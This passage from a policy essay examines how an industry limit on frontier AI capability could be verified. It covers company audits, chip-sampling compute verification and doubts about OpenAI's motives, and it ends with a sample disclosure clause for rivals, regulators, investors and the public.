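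On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed that each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the January deadline. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, so these deadlines will at least show which companies take the Accord seriously.

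The audits may not raise p. The auditor assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", but the Accord sets no capability limit, so a company whose own limit is very lax could pass with excellent marks. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is also no common auditor or single testing method, so two clean reports may mean different things. The companies plan to meet regularly to set standards, and Altman has suggested discussing perplexity at those meetings. They would be a natural place to agree on a limit for the auditors to check.

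Illinois requires audits by law, which has a clear advantage over the Accord because a company cannot drop a statutory duty when it becomes inconvenient. How well such a duty supports a capability limit depends on the terms of the audit. An auditor who reads only the company's summary will miss a false measurement, but one who can rerun the measurement, choose her own sample of models and publish her opinion has a fair chance of finding it. The law can also make refusing to cooperate an offense in itself, so that a company does not benefit from hiding the evidence.

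There may not be enough qualified auditors, since the Frontier Model Forum says that few organizations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. The science of testing is also immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results often reveal little beyond the specific settings of the test. An honest auditor may therefore have to report that she could not determine whether a model was below the limit, and the rules should cover that outcome.

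### Checking the computers

Compute verification involves inspecting the chips instead of the model. Yonadav Shavit proposed one such system in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights they were working on, and the developer would keep a record of each training run. Inspectors would sample chips, then repeat small parts of the training to confirm that the recorded run produces the saved fingerprints.

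Sampling catches large violations much more easily than small ones. If a company uses 2 percent of its chips for a forbidden run and inspectors pick 100 chips at random, the chance that they find at least one of those chips is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. If it uses 0.2 percent, the chance is 18 percent. Sampling therefore suits limits on frontier training, which needs a large share of a company's chips, but not limits on small models trained with the help of large ones.

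Inspectors would learn how much computing a company did and for which declared run, but not how capable the resulting model was, and they would miss unregistered chips. The method is better suited to verifying a pause. A record of what the chips were doing could reveal whether OpenAI had stopped training in September. Electricity use alone would not, since the same chips can serve customers. Rivals have no such system to rely on today, and Fist and colleagues want governments to speed up work on these technologies so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements.

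### Whether the calls for limits are self-serving

A sceptic may still doubt that the companies want any of this. *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'* (Nemitz, 2026) compares OpenAI's lobbying record with a policy paper in which the company called for auditing regimes. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety plans and imposed liability for catastrophes, and the governor vetoed it. Nemitz also cites an investigation that found OpenAI and other large companies helped weaken Europe's code of practice. He asks whether OpenAI's proposals would create "a regulatory moat that only well-resourced incumbents like OpenAI can navigate".

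He wrote in April, seven months before the proposal on perplexity, but the worry applies to it too. If evaluations cost $50 million a year (an invented figure), they would take 0.1 percent of a company's $50 billion revenue but 10 percent of a smaller rival's $500 million. A leading company could welcome such a rule just because it hurts smaller rivals more.

A sceptic could also say that OpenAI gives up nothing by making the proposal, because Pachocki named neither a value nor a date. The timing is also convenient, because a company that expects regulation may prefer to help write it. In *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, do Rosario (2026) notes that the proposal came just after Democrats made large gains in the midterm elections, which could lead to more scrutiny from Congress.

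These two suspicions don't fit together very well, because a limit that doesn't constrain the leader can't do much to hold back its competitors, and one that binds would affect the leader first. With a floor of 0.75 on log-perplexity, a company at 0.76 has almost no room to improve, while a company at 0.82 can keep improving until it has caught up. The burden of evaluations is a fairer complaint, but legislators can exempt small developers, as California and New York already do for their main duties.

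A company's motives also matter less once others can enforce the limit. Car makers may support a brake safety standard because it hurts a competitor, but the brakes still work just as well. The charge of empty talk is harder to answer. OpenAI could best do so by naming a value for the limit that one of its next models would reach, accepting an outside judge, and supporting a law with penalties. Until it does, sceptics can reasonably argue that OpenAI gave something up with the pauses and the publication but has not yet given anything up for the proposed limit.

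### Different evidence for different audiences

Rivals need to know quickly whether a developer has crossed the line. If a company is deciding in March whether to start a training run, a careful report on its competitor in September comes too late. But rivals are also the people a developer most wants to keep its methods from. According to CNA, AI companies already worry that evaluators' staff could carry proprietary information to competitors. An intermediary who reports only "above" or "below" within a few days would give rivals most of what they need while revealing little about the developer's methods.

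Governments can receive information that rivals and the public should not, such as the details of a weapons test. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, developers would send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Governments can also demand documents, but this can be slow. California says in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, according to a CyberScoop report relayed by The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

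Confidential evidence satisfies the public only if people trust the government that receives it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the US administration was keeping its rulebook for frontier models private in August. A coalition then asked for its release in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), arguing that the public must be able to oversee the government's review of models. If neither the evidence nor the standard is public, people have to trust both the company and the government.

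Investors have a different interest, because keeping a limit may cost them money. They need to know what would trigger a pause, how long it might last, and what the company could lose in court if it ignored the limit. Securities law punishes companies for misleading investors, so a commitment in a prospectus generally binds a company more than the same commitment in an essay. The line about release timelines in Anthropic's filing drew attention partly for this reason.

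Most people cannot judge a loss curve or a safety case, so they rely on those who can. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, point out that food and drug makers are not allowed to be the only judges of their own products' safety. They want government, academia and civil society to help both set and check AI thresholds. For the public, an evaluator's independence and freedom to describe what she was not allowed to see may matter more than any single measurement.

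A drafter can provide for all four audiences in the same clause (the wording is invented):

Within 5 days of each test, the evaluator tells every party to the agreement whether the model is above or below the limit. Within 30 days, she sends the regulator a full report and publishes a version that lists everything she could not examine and who prevented it. If the company has to stop training, it tells its investors within 4 days.
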